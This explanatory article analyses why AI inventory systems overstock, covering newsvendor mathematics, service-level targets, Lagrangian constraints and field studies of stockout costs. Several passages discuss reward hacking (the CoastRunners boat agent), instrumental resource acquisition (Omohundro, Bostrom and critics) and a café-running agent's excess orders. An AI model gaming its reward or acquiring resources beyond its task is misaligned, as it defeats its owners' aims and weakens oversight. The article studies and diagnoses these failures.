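# How stockout penalties, service-level targets and holding-cost errors make AI systems overstock

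## What an inventory system is rewarded for and what counts as overstocking

Inventory control means deciding how much of each item to order, and when, before knowing how much customers will want. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October 2025 a single trained AI system was handling replenishment for every product on Tmall, Alibaba's retail platform, across more than a million pairings of product and warehouse.

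Suppose a warehouse run by such a system has a year's supply of printer paper, far more than it needs, and more arrives every Monday. This surplus could have several causes, and the stock would look the same under each. The designers may have penalised running out so heavily that a year's supply is the best answer to the problem they set. The system may be forecasting a surge in demand that isn't coming, or a software fault may have placed the same order five times. AI safety research also suggests that a capable system might gather resources because they would help with almost anything it went on to do.

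### Why anyone holds spare stock

Uncertain demand alone is enough to make a seller hold more stock than an average week requires. A shop that typically sells 100 cartons a week will sell 70 in some weeks and 140 in others. Lead time, the delay between placing an order and receiving it, adds to the stock needed, because what the shop has on hand or already on its way must last until the new order arrives.

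A stockout happens when demand exceeds the stock on hand. Some customers will accept a backorder, meaning the shop takes the order now and fills it later. The others leave, and the shop loses the sale. Inventory theorists have often assumed backorders because the mathematics is simpler, but lost sales are the better assumption for most retail. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues at Amazon, 2025) cites research in which only about 17% of customers would delay a purchase when the item was out of stock.

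Against all this stands the holding cost, the cost of keeping one unit for one period. It includes the capital locked up in the goods, storage, insurance, spoilage, and obsolescence when the goods go out of date. Stock that a seller holds above expected demand, as protection against uncertainty, is safety stock. A common way to manage it is the base-stock rule: fix a target for stock on hand plus stock on order, less backorders, and have each order restore the target. With a target of 170, 60 units on the shelf and 40 in a truck, the order is 70. (Leave out the truck and the order is 110, which is how a simple bookkeeping slip becomes a stockpile.)

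Overstocking has to mean holding more stock than is best, and the best amount depends on which costs and which forecast are used to calculate it. Holding more than customers will probably buy isn't enough to count as overstocking, because every sensible shop does that.

### How a reward turns into orders

In reinforcement learning, as Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *AI Finds A Way*, a program called an agent learns to maximise a numerical reward through repeated trial and error. The rule it ends up with, from situation to action, is its policy. In the simplest problem that Maggiar and colleagues studied, the reward for each period is:

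price × units sold − purchase cost × units bought − penalty × sales missed − holding cost × units left over

Nothing in that line mentions safety stock. The agent has to find out for itself that some is worth having.

Training begins with a neural network that takes in a product's costs, its last 32 periods of demand and its current stock, and puts out an order quantity. A simulator runs the network through 100 periods for each of 40,000 invented products and adds up the reward. Every step of the simulation is a differentiable formula, so the software can calculate how the total would change if each weight in the network moved a little. It moves the weights in the direction that raises the reward, and does this over and over for 1,000 passes through the data. (Alibaba's system uses a different method, which learns an estimate of the long-run cost of each order, but the reward steers it in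 the same way.)

On 100,000 new products, the policy Maggiar and colleagues trained earned within half a percent of the best possible policy, which knew the true distribution of demand when the agent did not. The agent also learned the base-stock rule without being told it, ordering one unit less for each extra unit in stock. If the numbers in the reward are wrong, a well-trained agent will reach the wrong stock level just as precisely.

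Written rewards, meaning the objectives that engineers actually code into a system, come in more than one form. *gym-invmgmt* (2026), an open benchmark for comparing ordering methods, has separate lines for revenue, procurement, goods held at each site, goods in transit, operating costs, shortages and an optional fixed fee per order. The fee applies only when goods physically ship, so a request that the supplier cannot fill at all costs the agent no fee. The textbook version is leaner. It charges b for each unit of unmet demand and h for each unit left over, and nothing else. (Here b means everything the reward takes away for one missed unit, so in the Amazon reward it is the lost margin plus the explicit penalty.)

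Alibaba uses neither version in production. Xie and colleagues explain that b and h are hard to put numbers on, partly because a shop cannot observe the demand it failed to serve. They train the Tmall system on a weighted mix of stockout rate and turnover time, both of which the company can measure. The stockout rate is the share of days that end out of stock. Turnover time is average stock divided by average daily sales, which gives the number of days a typical unit stays in stock. Someone still has to choose the relative weight, which replaces b and h in setting the trade-off between running out and holding more stock.

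Older ordering systems use one program, built for accuracy, to forecast demand, and then an optimiser to calculate an order from the forecast and the costs. Wrong costs cause overstocking here too, but these systems are easier to investigate because an auditor can read the forecast separately. An agent like Amazon's goes straight from past sales to an order, and any forecast it makes is hidden in the network's weights.

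A language model told to run a shop may be given only general goals. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, put Google's Gemini, nicknamed Mona, in charge of a café in Stockholm. According to AP's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026), its instructions were to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the operational details. The instructions AP describes include no penalty for missed sales or excess stock. The agent ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits. It also ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove, according to Andon Labs' own account, quoted in Willison (2026).

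Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that by November the café was logging fewer than 10 purchases on most days. At that rate, and one napkin per purchase, 6,000 napkins last more than a year and a half. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs gave AP a more mundane explanation than hoarding. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and when the record of an old order drops out, the model has no trace of having placed it. The bread orders fit that account fairly well. On some days far too much bread arrived. On others the agent missed the bakery's deadline and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu, which presumably would not keep happening if the agent were trying to stockpile.

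### Mis-specification and instrumental acquisition

Objective mis-specification is a mismatch between the written reward and what the system's owner wants. The standard example, which Dharna and colleagues retell, is an agent that researchers trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the in-game score as the reward. The researchers wanted it to win races, but the game also gives points for hitting targets, and the agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, catching fire and crashing into other boats, and scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the course. The warehouse equivalent is a reward that charges almost nothing for storage. The agent fills the building and collects a high reward, and more training will not help because the reward does not treat overstocking as an error.

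Instrumental acquisition is gathering resources beyond what the assigned task needs because they would help with many possible later aims. The idea goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain drives, including one to acquire resources. He defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, says the reason is that more space, time, matter and free energy help with almost any goal. On this view, even a chess-playing robot would try to steal resources unless its designers were very careful.

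The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), arguing that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because they have instrumental reasons to. He avoids the word "drive", which suggests a psychological urge that his argument doesn't depend on.

Other philosophers doubt that the instrumental convergence thesis supports as much as people infer from it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to study an agent whose desires are picked at random. He finds some biases, including one towards choices that leave less to chance, but does not think such an agent's choices are more likely than not to promote resource acquisition. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, challenges the use of instrumental convergence in arguments that AI systems will seek power.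 If these critics are right, a full warehouse is weaker evidence of resource seeking than readers of Omohundro may think.

A more basic difficulty is that all safety stock is a means to something else. The seventy spare cartons are there so that a busy week doesn't empty the shelf. Showing that a system holds stock "instrumentally" therefore doesn't show anything unusual. The stock would be suspicious only if it served aims other than supplying customers.

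The two explanations also overlap more than their definitions suggest. In a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom considers an agent with the modest goal of making 32 paperclips. If there were no penalty for using extra resources, it could keep acquiring them forever to recheck that it had really made 32. An ordering agent with free storage is in a similar position, because each extra case slightly lowers the chance of running out and no term in the reward penalizes the extra stock. An outsider could call this runaway acquisition, but an engineer would attribute it to a missing holding cost and could fix it by adding one.

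### Four stock levels and the gaps between them

To work this out for a particular warehouse, it helps to distinguish four stock levels, each defined just after an order arrives. Where there is a lead time, each level also includes stock on order, minus backorders.

- A is the level that is best under true costs and correct demand.
- B is the level that is best under the written reward and correct demand.
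- C is the level that is best under the written reward and the system's own forecasts.
- D is the actual stock.

B minus A is the specification gap, the excess stock that comes from writing the wrong objective. C minus B is the forecast gap, which comes from wrong forecasts of demand or lead times. D minus C is the residual, the stock that neither the written reward nor the system's forecasts justify.

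Calculating D requires a stock count. Calculating C requires the reward code and the forecasts, and if the agent keeps no separate forecast, someone has to reconstruct what it expects. Calculating A requires the true costs, which the owner may never have worked out. The Stockholm café is awkward in another way, because "run it profitably" is close to what the owner wants, which leaves little room for a specification gap. If Petersson is right about the forgotten orders, much of the napkin pile is residual.

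An invented product illustrates the size of these gaps. Its weekly demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 30, so demand falls between 70 and 130 in about two weeks out of three. A unit costs 12 to buy and sells for 20. Delivery is immediate, unmet demand is lost, and unsold units carry over to the next week. A missed sale costs the business its margin of 8, assuming the customer comes back as usual.

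The product comes in a durable version and a short-lived one. The true holding cost of the durable item is 0.058 a week, which is 25% of its purchase cost spread over a year. The true holding cost of the short-lived item is 2.00 a week, because it loses value on the shelf. One missed sale costs as much as storing a durable unit for more than two and a half years or a short-lived unit for four weeks, so the right amount of safety stock is much smaller for the short-lived item.

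Now let someone copy the durable item's holding cost onto the short-lived item by mistake. Let the system also forecast average demand of 120 when the truth is 100, and let a stock count find 300 units. The critical ratio, b/(b+h), is the probability of meeting all demand at which expected cost is lowest, and it fixes the first three levels:

| Level | Holding cost used | Mean demand used | Units | Gap from the level above |
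|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 100 | 125 | |
| B | 0.058 | 100 | 173 | 48 (specification) |
| C | 0.058 | 120 | 193 | 20 (forecast) |
| D | | | 300 | 107 (residual) |

Gaps can be negative, so they can cancel each other out. If the same system had forecast average demand of 52 instead of 120, C would have been 125, exactly the right stock, and nobody could have detected the wrong holding cost by counting stock until the forecast improved.

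That leaves 107 units unexplained. They could come from a duplicated order, a supplier's minimum order size, or a policy that had not finished training. Any instrumental acquisition would also be included in the 107 units, and distinguishing it from the other causes takes tests beyond the arithmetic.

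## How a stockout penalty sets the stock level

The best stock levels for the invented product, 125 units for the short-lived version and 173 for the durable one, came from the critical ratio b/(b+h). Inventory theorists call this calculation the newsvendor rule, after a vendor who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. The same calculation shows that a wrong penalty can produce less extra stock than most people would guess, as long as demand never rises too far above its average.

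### The value of one more unit

Let S be the stock at the start of a period. The expected cost of the period is

h × (expected units left over) + b × (expected units short)

The quickest way to find the best S is to work out what one more unit would do. If demand turns out to be S or less, the extra unit is left over and costs h. If demand is higher, the extra unit goes to a customer who would otherwise have missed out, and it saves b. Write F(S) for the probability that demand is S or less. Adding the unit then changes the expected cost by

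h × F(S) − b × (1 − F(S))

When S is small, running out is likely, so the second term is larger and adding stock lowers the cost. F(S) rises with S, so the two terms eventually balance, and any further unit costs more than it saves. Setting the expression to zero gives F(S) = b/(b+h) at this balance point.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newsvendor Inventory Problem*, a teaching handout, applies this to a gift shop that buys silver ornaments for $55 each, sells them for $80 before Christmas and clears any leftovers at $40 in January. Each ornament the shop is short costs it $25 in profit and each one left over costs $15, so the critical ratio is 25/40, or 0.625. Demand will be 5, 6, 7 or 8 ornaments, with probabilities of 20%, 25%, 30% and 25%. The chance of meeting all demand is 45% with six ornaments, which is below the critical ratio, and 75% with seven, so the shop should buy seven. The seventh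 ornament adds $7 to expected profit, and an eighth would reduce it by $5.

The stockout penalty b and the holding cost h affect the best stock level only through their ratio, b/h. Setting the stockout penalty ten times too high therefore has the same effect on stock as setting the holding cost ten times too low. Switching from dollars to cents multiplies both by a hundred, so it doesn't change the best stock level.

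The problem of setting a stock level began in banking, where Edgeworth worked out how much cash a bank should keep to meet random withdrawals in *The mathematical theory of banking* (1888). The modern version goes back to *Optimal Inventory Policy* by Arrow, Harris and Marschak (1951). Some earlier writers had started from an acceptable chance of running out. Arrow and colleagues pointed out that choosing such a number involves an unstated judgement about the damage a stockout does, and they put that damage into the equation as a penalty.

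### Ordering every week and waiting for delivery

A newspaper vendor who buys one copy too many loses what it cost, because it can't be sold the next day. A carton left over on Sunday can be sold on Monday in place of a new one, so the shop loses only a week's holding cost by buying it early. If the shop had to throw away unsold units of the durable item every week, it would lose the purchase price of 12 on each one. The critical ratio would then be 8/20 and the best stock about 92 units, which is less than average demand.

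Because the item keeps, the ratio is 8/8.058, or 0.9928. Normally distributed demand is at most 2.447 standard deviations above its mean 99.28% of the time, so the best stock is 100 + 2.447 × 30, or about 173. For the short-lived item, the ratio is 8/10, the multiplier is 0.842 and the best stock is about 125. If the costs and the demand distribution don't change from week to week, neither does S, and the best policy is a base-stock rule with S as its target.

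If deliveries take L weeks, next week's order will arrive L+1 weeks from now, so the stock on hand and on order has to cover L+1 weeks of demand. Average demand over that period is L+1 times the weekly average, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of L+1 because busy and quiet weeks partly cancel out. With an eight-week lead time, the mean is 900 and the standard deviation is 90.

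If customers wait for their goods and b is the charge per unit for each week of waiting, a base-stock policy is optimal and a newsvendor equation still gives its target, a classic result restated in *Projected Inventory Level Policies for Lost Sales Inventory Systems* (2021). If customers leave instead, the best order can depend on when each outstanding delivery is due. Alvo, Russo and Kanoria (2023) warn in *Neural Inventory Control in Networks via Hindsight Differentiable Policy Optimization* that a base-stock rule may perform poorly in this case.

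The base-stock rule does better as the stockout penalty rises. *Partial Backorder Inventory System* (2024) reports that, with lost sales, base-stock policies approach the optimum when the penalty is much larger than the holding cost. *Stochastic Leadtimes and Order Crossover* (2026) reports a similar pattern for random lead times, where a later order can arrive before an earlier one. There, the base-stock rule costs 2.90% more than the best policy on average when the penalty equals the holding cost, and 1.25% more when the penalty is 19 times the holding cost. Because stockpiles come from high penalties, the base-stock rule is a reasonable guide to stockpiling.

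### Per unit, per day or per stockout

An engineer can charge for stockouts in different units, and a number that is right in one of them will be wrong in another.

A charge per unit short suits a shop whose customers leave when an item is out of stock, since each missed sale loses one margin, while a charge per unit per day late suits orders that customers wait for. Suppose the right figure is 8 per unit short, but a programmer enters it as 8 per unit per day, and each late unit waits a week for the next delivery. The agent then pays 56 per late unit instead of 8. This raises the durable item's critical ratio from 0.9928 to 0.9990 and its best stock from 173 to 192. The short-lived item's ratio rises from 0.80 to 0.97 and its best stock from 125 to 155. If a supplier fails for a month, the charge reaches 240 per unit.

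Arrow and colleagues also allowed for a fixed charge. Their penalty is A + B × (units short), where A is charged once per stockout, however many units short. With A alone, an extra unit helps only if it prevents the stockout, so the best S depends on the chance that demand exceeds the stock by exactly one unit. An agent charged only A gets the same penalty whether it turns away one customer or fifty. The stockout rate in Alibaba's training objective also ignores the size of the shortage, because it counts days rather than lost sales. For the short-lived item, a flat charge of about 171 per stockout leads to the same best stock, 125 units, as a charge of 8 per missed sale. If the 171 is mistakenly entered as a charge per unit, the best stock rises to 168.

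### How much stock a wrong penalty adds

Now suppose someone types 80 instead of 8. The durable item's ratio rises to 0.9993, and its best stock rises by 22 units to about 196. The short-lived item's ratio rises to 0.976, and its best stock rises by 34 units to about 159. These increases are roughly a fifth and a third of a week's sales.

The increase is so small because the normal distribution has a thin tail. At the best stock level, the chance of running out is h/(b+h). The chance that normal demand exceeds its mean by more than z standard deviations shrinks roughly like e^(−z²/2). Setting the two equal gives z ≈ √(2 ln(b/h)), so safety stock grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of b/h. This approximation overstates z at everyday ratios, but it shows fairly well how slowly z grows. For the durable item, a penalty a thousand times too high raises the best stock to 230 units,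 and one a million times too high raises it to 270.

In the running example, if the forecast is right and demand is normal, 300 durable units are the best stock only if each missed sale costs more than four billion. An auditor who finds 300 units of a product like this can more or less rule out a mistyped penalty as the whole explanation.

When demand instead follows a power law, the chance that it exceeds x falls in proportion to x^(−a), where a is the tail exponent. With an exponent of 2, doubling x only cuts the chance to a quarter. The best stock is the x at which this chance equals h/(b+h), and it grows as (b/h)^(1/a) once b is much larger than h. Setting the penalty ten times too high then multiplies the whole stock by about 3.2 if the exponent is 2, and by about 6.8 if it is 1.2.

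*On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor* (Das, Dhara and Natarajan, 2018) collects estimates of this exponent. It is typically below 2 for books in Italy, about 1.2 for books on Amazon and about 1.04 for films, using Netflix ratings as a proxy for demand. These figures seem mostly to describe how sales differ from one title to the next, so they are relevant to a shop stocking a new novel that could flop or become a bestseller, but much less so to weekly sales of printer paper. The paper also cites a study of 36 spare parts at a European car maker, which is closer to the warehouse problem. Heavy-tailed distributions often fitted best there too.

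A cautious ordering system can act as if demand had a heavy tail even when it doesn't. In 1958 the economist Herbert Scarf proposed a rule for sellers who know only the mean and standard deviation of demand: choose the stock that does best against the worst distribution with that mean and standard deviation. Unless b/h is very low, the answer is

mean + ½ × standard deviation × (√(b/h) − √(h/b))

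As Das and colleagues explain, this is also the best stock for a particular distribution with a tail exponent of 2. The durable item's target becomes 275 units, although 173 would be enough. The extra 100 or so units are a forecast gap, since the system is in effect planning for the wrong demand. With a tenfold error in the penalty, the target is 657 units.

With average weekly demand of 100 in every case, the best stock grows like this:

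| Penalty per missed sale | Short-lived item, normal demand | Durable item, normal demand | Durable item, Scarf's rule | Durable item, power law with exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (correct) | 125 | 173 | 275 | 589 |
| 80 | 159 | 196 | 657 | 1,858 |
| 800 | 184 | 214 | 1,862 | 5,872 |
| 8,000 | 204 | 230 | 5,671 | 18,570 |

A heavier tail can lower the best stock level. With the correct penalty, the same power law gives the short-lived item a best stock of 112, compared with 125 for normal demand, because demand is low in most weeks and a critical ratio of 0.8 sets a stock level that isn't far into the tail. *Distribution-free expectation operators for robust pricing and stocking with heavy-tailed demand* (2024) reports a similar result for a worst-case version of the problem, in which allowing heavier tails always raises the cost but can raise or lower the best order.

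Long lead times and stock spread across many locations increase the excess even when demand is normally distributed. With an eight-week lead time, the standard deviation is three times as large, so raising b/h tenfold adds 66 durable units instead of 22. If sixteen shops each keep their own buffer, the chain holds about 1,060 extra units. A central warehouse serving all sixteen would hold about 265, because the shops' busy and quiet weeks partly cancel out and the standard deviation of their total demand is only four times that of one shop. Alvo and colleagues cite better forecasts from pooled demand as one reason to hold most stock centrally. Pooling reduces the excess less if the shops tend to be busy at the same time, and research that Das and colleagues cite finds that the reduction can be much smaller when demand has a heavy tail.

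### What a stockout costs in practice

Whether a stockout penalty is too high depends on what stockouts cost, which few retailers have measured. Anderson, Fitzsimons and Simester (2006) measured this cost in *Measuring and Mitigating the Costs of Stockouts*, using a mail-order catalogue that sold bedding and home accessories. Over five weeks, 22,921 customers ordered about 63,000 items, of which 21.9% were out of stock. The researchers tracked what happened to each order and then followed the customers for 13 months.

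Customers bought and kept 86% of the items that were in stock, against 62% of those that weren't. When an item was out of stock, they were also less likely to keep the rest of the order, presumably because some items, such as pillowcases and sheets, are meant to match. The lost profit was $8.76 on the missing item, $4.37 on the rest of the order and $9.56 on later orders, or $22.69 in total. An engineer who counted only the missing item would set the penalty at about 39% of that total.

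The loss on later orders is the hardest part to measure. Anderson and colleagues found that catalogue customers whose whole order was out of stock bought about 22% less afterwards than customers whose order was all in stock, after adjusting for how recently, how often and how much each customer had bought. Without that adjustment, stockouts seem to make people buy more, because the best customers order the most and so run into the most stockouts.

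But the telephone staff were also testing different responses to stockouts, and for about half of the missing items they offered a discount to customers who would wait. Customers offered the discount cut their later orders the most. Where staff only said the item was out of stock, later orders fell by about 4%, which was not statistically significant, although this group was small. Some of the $9.56 may therefore be the cost of offering discounts rather than of running out.

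Anderson and colleagues used a newsvendor formula to calculate that the firm's best stockout probability was 12.2%, or 20.0% if it ignored the costs they had measured. Because 21.9% of the firm's items were out of stock, they concluded that it was apparently ignoring those costs. But the calculation seems to count one loss twice. The formula already deducts the full margin of $28.72 for every unit short, and the $22.69 they add includes the profit lost on that same unit. If $22.69 is the whole cost of a unit short, and a leftover unit costs $7.17 (what the firm paid less what it recovers in clearance), the best probability is 7.17/(7.17 + 22.69), or 24%, which would mean the firm was stocking about the right amount.

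The same mistake is easy to make when writing a reward that already includes revenue. Adding an explicit penalty equal to the margin doubles b, which in the running example raises the stock level from 173 to 181 units for the durable item and from 125 to 137 units for the short-lived item.

Later field studies also find that stockouts hurt future business. *Multiyear Impact of Backorder Delays* estimates that a delayed order reduces a customer's orders the following year by 2.1% on average, and by 6.1% if the delay is longer than 10 days. This cost the retailer in the study up to $25 million a year in profit. In online groceries, *Navigating online order fulfillment failures* (Amorim, Eng-Larsson and Rooderkerk, 2025) found that customers took 7.22% longer on average to order again after an order with missing or substituted items. Substitutes saved the immediate sale but often made the delay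 longer.

Stockout penalties can also be too low. Lim, Rabinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Stockout Costs and Optimal Stockout Rates*, studied an online seller of misshapen fruit and vegetables. They estimated how much money would compensate customers for finding an item unavailable, and showed that a seller who leaves this amount out of the calculation will tolerate too many stockouts.

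The catalogue data also suggest that a flat charge per day late is a poor model of the sales lost to delays. The share of items that customers bought and kept fell from 86% with no delay to 74% with a delay of one to five days. It barely changed for delays of up to 20 days, then fell to 54% for delays of more than 40. For short delays, a single charge per unit fits the data better than a daily charge.

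Another company should not use any of these figures in its reward without adjusting them. Most of the catalogue's customers waited for missing items, which few shoppers in physical stores would do.

### When a very high penalty is right

Arrow and colleagues defined the penalty as what an organisation would be willing to pay to meet the demand it couldn't serve. To show how high that might be, they quoted Richard III offering his kingdom for a horse. They intended the method for hospitals as well as businesses. When a hospital runs out of a medicine that has no substitute, a patient goes untreated, and the medicine's profit margin doesn't measure that loss.

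For spare parts, financial losses alone can justify an extreme ratio of stockout penalty to storage cost. A pump seal might fail about once in a hundred weeks and cost 1 a week to store. A replacement takes a week to arrive, and a failure with no spare on hand costs the factory 50,000 in lost production. The first spare prevents that loss in about 1% of weeks, so it is worth about 500 a week. A second helps only if two seals fail in the same week, which happens about once in 20,000 weeks, but it is still worth about 2.50 a week, more than the 1 it costs to store. A third would be worth less than its storage cost.

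The factory should therefore hold two seals, nearly four years' supply, when the reward sets b at 50,000 times h. Neither number is a mistake, though an auditor could find both alarming. The reward would be wrong only if 50,000 times h were far from the actual cost of a stopped line. Arrow and colleagues accepted that, outside purely commercial organisations, people can estimate such penalties only roughly. A rough estimate is enough for the seal, because any penalty between about 20,000 and 6 million times h leads to the same two spares.

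## How service-level targets imply penalties nobody chose

The cost of a stockout is hard to measure, so most companies set a target, such as 99% availability, instead of estimating it. *Service-Level Agreement with Dynamic Inventory Policy* (Hosseinifard, Shao and Talluri, 2020) cites a survey in which 91% of organisations managed their suppliers through service-level agreements, which are contracts that set such targets.

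Setting a service-level target doesn't require an estimate of lost goodwill, and anyone with the sales records can check whether it was met. But an ordering system that aims for a target still trades stockouts against storage, so every target implies a stockout penalty, usually one that nobody has examined.

### Three measures of the same ten weeks

"99% availability" can mean several things. Suppose a shop starts each of ten weeks with 130 cartons, and customers ask for 80, 110, 95, 150, 100, 70, 120, 105, 90 and 80. The shop runs out once, on the Saturday of the fourth week, and misses 20 sales.

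- The cycle service level is the share of replenishment periods that end without a stockout. Here it is 9/10, or 90%.
- The fill rate is the share of units demanded that the shop supplies at once from stock. Here it is 980/1,000, or 98%.
- The stockout rate, which counts days, is 2/70, or 2.9%.

The cycle service level would still be 90% whether the shop had missed one sale that week or two hundred, since only the fill rate depends on how many units were missing.

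To predict the first two measures for a stock level S, let F(S) again be the probability that a week's demand is S or less:

cycle service level = F(S)

fill rate = 1 − (expected units short) / (average demand)

The stockout rate also depends on when in the week the stock runs out. In the running example, a stock of 143 units gives a fill rate of 99%, a cycle service level of only about 92.5% and, if demand is independent from day to day, a stockout rate of about 1.4%. Raising the cycle service level to 99% takes 170 units, which increases safety stock by about 60%, from 43 units to 70.

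Tan, Paul and colleagues (2017) note in *Mitigating Inventory Overstocking* that most managers associate "service level" with the fill rate, but the term also covers the cycle service level. If a manager asks for 99% and means the fill rate, an engineer may code the cycle service level into the system's reward instead. The system will then reach a 99% cycle service level, so checking that measure will not reveal the mistake.

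The fill rate is sometimes stricter than the cycle service level. If a product sells 10 units in 49 weeks out of 50 and 1,000 in the other, starting each week with 10 in stock gives a cycle service level of 98% but a fill rate of 34%. The right measure depends on what customers need. Hosseinifard and colleagues point out that counting fully served periods suits buyers who get no value from a partial delivery, such as a hospital department that needs an operating room for a certain number of hours.

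### The penalty inside a target

Under the newsvendor rule, the cheapest probability of meeting all demand is b/(b+h). A cycle service level is also a probability of meeting all demand, so a target of x is the cheapest choice only if x = b/(b+h). Rearranging gives

b/h = x/(1 − x)

A 99% target therefore implies that missing a sale costs 99 times as much as storing a unit for a week, and a 99.9% target implies 999 times. Because the short-lived item costs far more to hold than the durable one, the same target implies very different penalties for the two:

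| Cycle service level | Implied b/h | Implied penalty, durable item | Implied penalty, short-lived item | Stock needed, normal demand | Stock needed, power law with exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 0.52 | 18 | 138 | 158 |
| 95% | 19 | 1.10 | 38 | 149 | 224 |
| 99% | 99 | 5.74 | 198 | 170 | 500 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 58 | 1,998 | 193 | 1,581 |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 580 | 19,998 | 212 | 5,000 |

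A service-level target of 100% implies an infinite stockout penalty. If demand has no upper limit, F(S) is below 1 for every S, so no amount of stock meets the target, and the stock needed grows without limit as the target approaches 100%. Real demand has a limit because the number of customers is finite, but the distributions that forecasters fit to sales data often have none. An optimiser works from the fitted distribution.

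Chen (2018), in *A Review and Analysis of Service Level Agreements and Chargebacks*, collected the published supplier requirements of large American retailers and found fill-rate targets from 80% to 100%, with more than half at 100%. Suppliers can accept a 100% target because the fines for missing it are finite. One bookseller, for example, charges $200 for each incomplete order. Suppose a supplier faces orders like the weekly demand in the running example, and a fine of 200 is its only cost of falling short. Its best stock of the short-lived item is then about 129 units, which fills 83% of orders completely. A program that treats 100% as a strict requirement rules out stocking less and paying the fine.

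The fines may have little to do with what a shortage costs. Chen quotes a supermarket chain that plotted its competitors' delivery fees and set its own at the midpoint.

With a fill-rate target, the implied penalty also depends on how much demand varies. Stocking 143 units gives a 99% fill rate and about a 92.5% probability of meeting all demand, which implies a b/h of about 12. If the standard deviation of weekly demand were 10 instead of 30, the same fill rate would imply a b/h of about 4.4. A company that sets one fill rate for both products therefore implies a penalty for missed sales, relative to holding cost, that is nearly three times as high for the one with more variable demand, even if both earn the same margin.

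### One target for every item

Suppose the company sets a 99% cycle service level for everything it sells. This works well for the durable item. The implied penalty of 5.74 is a little below the true 8, the stock is 170 units instead of 173, and the error costs about 0.04 a week.

For the short-lived item, the target implies a penalty of 198 for each missed sale, which costs only 8. The system holds 170 units when 125 would be best, so its safety stock is 70 units instead of 25. The 45 extra units reduce missed sales from 3.3 a week to 0.1, which saves 26 a week in lost margin but adds 83 in holding costs.

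The specification gap of 45 units is almost as large as the 48 units that came from copying the wrong holding cost, but this time nobody made a typing error and the target looks reasonable. Switching both items to a 99% fill rate doesn't solve the problem, because the resulting 143 units is 18 too many for the short-lived item and 30 too few for the durable one.

### A weight, a constraint or a bonus

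The effect of a target also depends on how engineers write it into the reward.

The simplest way is to subtract a fixed amount for each percentage point of the stockout rate. The agent then adds stock until the next point of availability costs more than it earns. Alibaba's objective works this way, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the objective values one point off the stockout rate at about two days of turnover time. In the running example, that weighting would lead to about 159 units for both versions, because turnover time doesn't depend on the holding cost per unit. A fixed weight does help when the last few points of availability are very expensive, because the agent will stop adding stock to reach them.

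A constraint is stricter. The agent has to minimise its costs while keeping, say, a fill rate of at least 99%. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for the Dynamic Inventory Routing Problem* (2025) notes that constrained forms of deep reinforcement learning generally enforce such limits on average or through penalties. A common method, Lagrangian relaxation, adds a penalty called a multiplier and lets the software find its size. For the running example, a 99% fill rate allows one missed sale a week, and the procedure is:

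1. Charge the agent the multiplier for each missed sale, on top of the lost margin of 8, and train it for a while.
2. Measure the average number of missed sales a week.
3. If it is above one, raise the multiplier in proportion to the excess. If it is below one, lower the multiplier in the same way, but not below zero.
4. Repeat.

For the short-lived item, the multiplier settles at about 17, which makes the total penalty about 25. For the durable item it falls to zero, because the lost margin alone justifies 173 units and a fill rate above 99.9%. In general, the multiplier is positive when the constraint binds and zero otherwise (*A simulation-optimization approach for fractional, profitability-oriented inventory control under service-level type constraints*, 2026), so a minimum service level can add stock but never remove it.

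The procedure goes wrong when the agent can't meet the target. Suppose a supplier has production problems, and the shop misses ten sales a week however much the agent orders. The excess is nine, so if each round raises the multiplier by a tenth of the excess, the multiplier goes up by 0.9 every round. After 1,000 rounds it reaches 900, and it will keep rising because a higher penalty doesn't fix the supplier's production problems.

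When supply recovers, the agent acts as if each missed sale cost 908. It aims for 185 units of the short-lived item, when the best level is 125. If demand follows the power law, it aims for about 1,070, when the best level is 112. The multiplier also falls much more slowly than it rose. Missed sales can't go below zero, so they can be at most one below the allowance. The multiplier therefore drops by at most 0.1 a round and takes nearly 9,000 rounds to get back to 17. With a 100% target the allowance is zero, so every missed sale raises the multiplier and nothing lowers it. An engineer can prevent all this by capping the multiplier, but the cap is itself a stockout penalty that someone has to choose.

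Strict targets make training harder even when the agent can meet them. In *Learning to replenish* (2026), which trained an agent over 5,000 simulated episodes to order medicines, higher minimum fill rates led to more stock, slower learning and lower average rewards.

The remaining option is a bonus or fine that depends only on whether the system meets the target. *Designing Service Level Contracts for Supply Chain Coordination* (Sieke, Seifert and Thonemann, 2012) studies contracts like this, in which a supplier pays a fixed penalty for each period it misses the agreed service level.

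Katok, Thomas and Davis (2008), in *Inventory Service-Level Agreements as Coordination Mechanisms*, worked out the best response to a bonus in a simple case and then tested how people responded. Demand was equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100, and a unit left over and a unit short each cost 1. Without a bonus, the best stock was 50. The researchers then added a bonus for reaching a 95% fill rate over either two or eight periods:

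| Bonus per period | Best stock, two-period review | Best stock, eight-period review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 54 | 51 |
| 25 | 70 | 86 |
| 50 | 92 | 88 |

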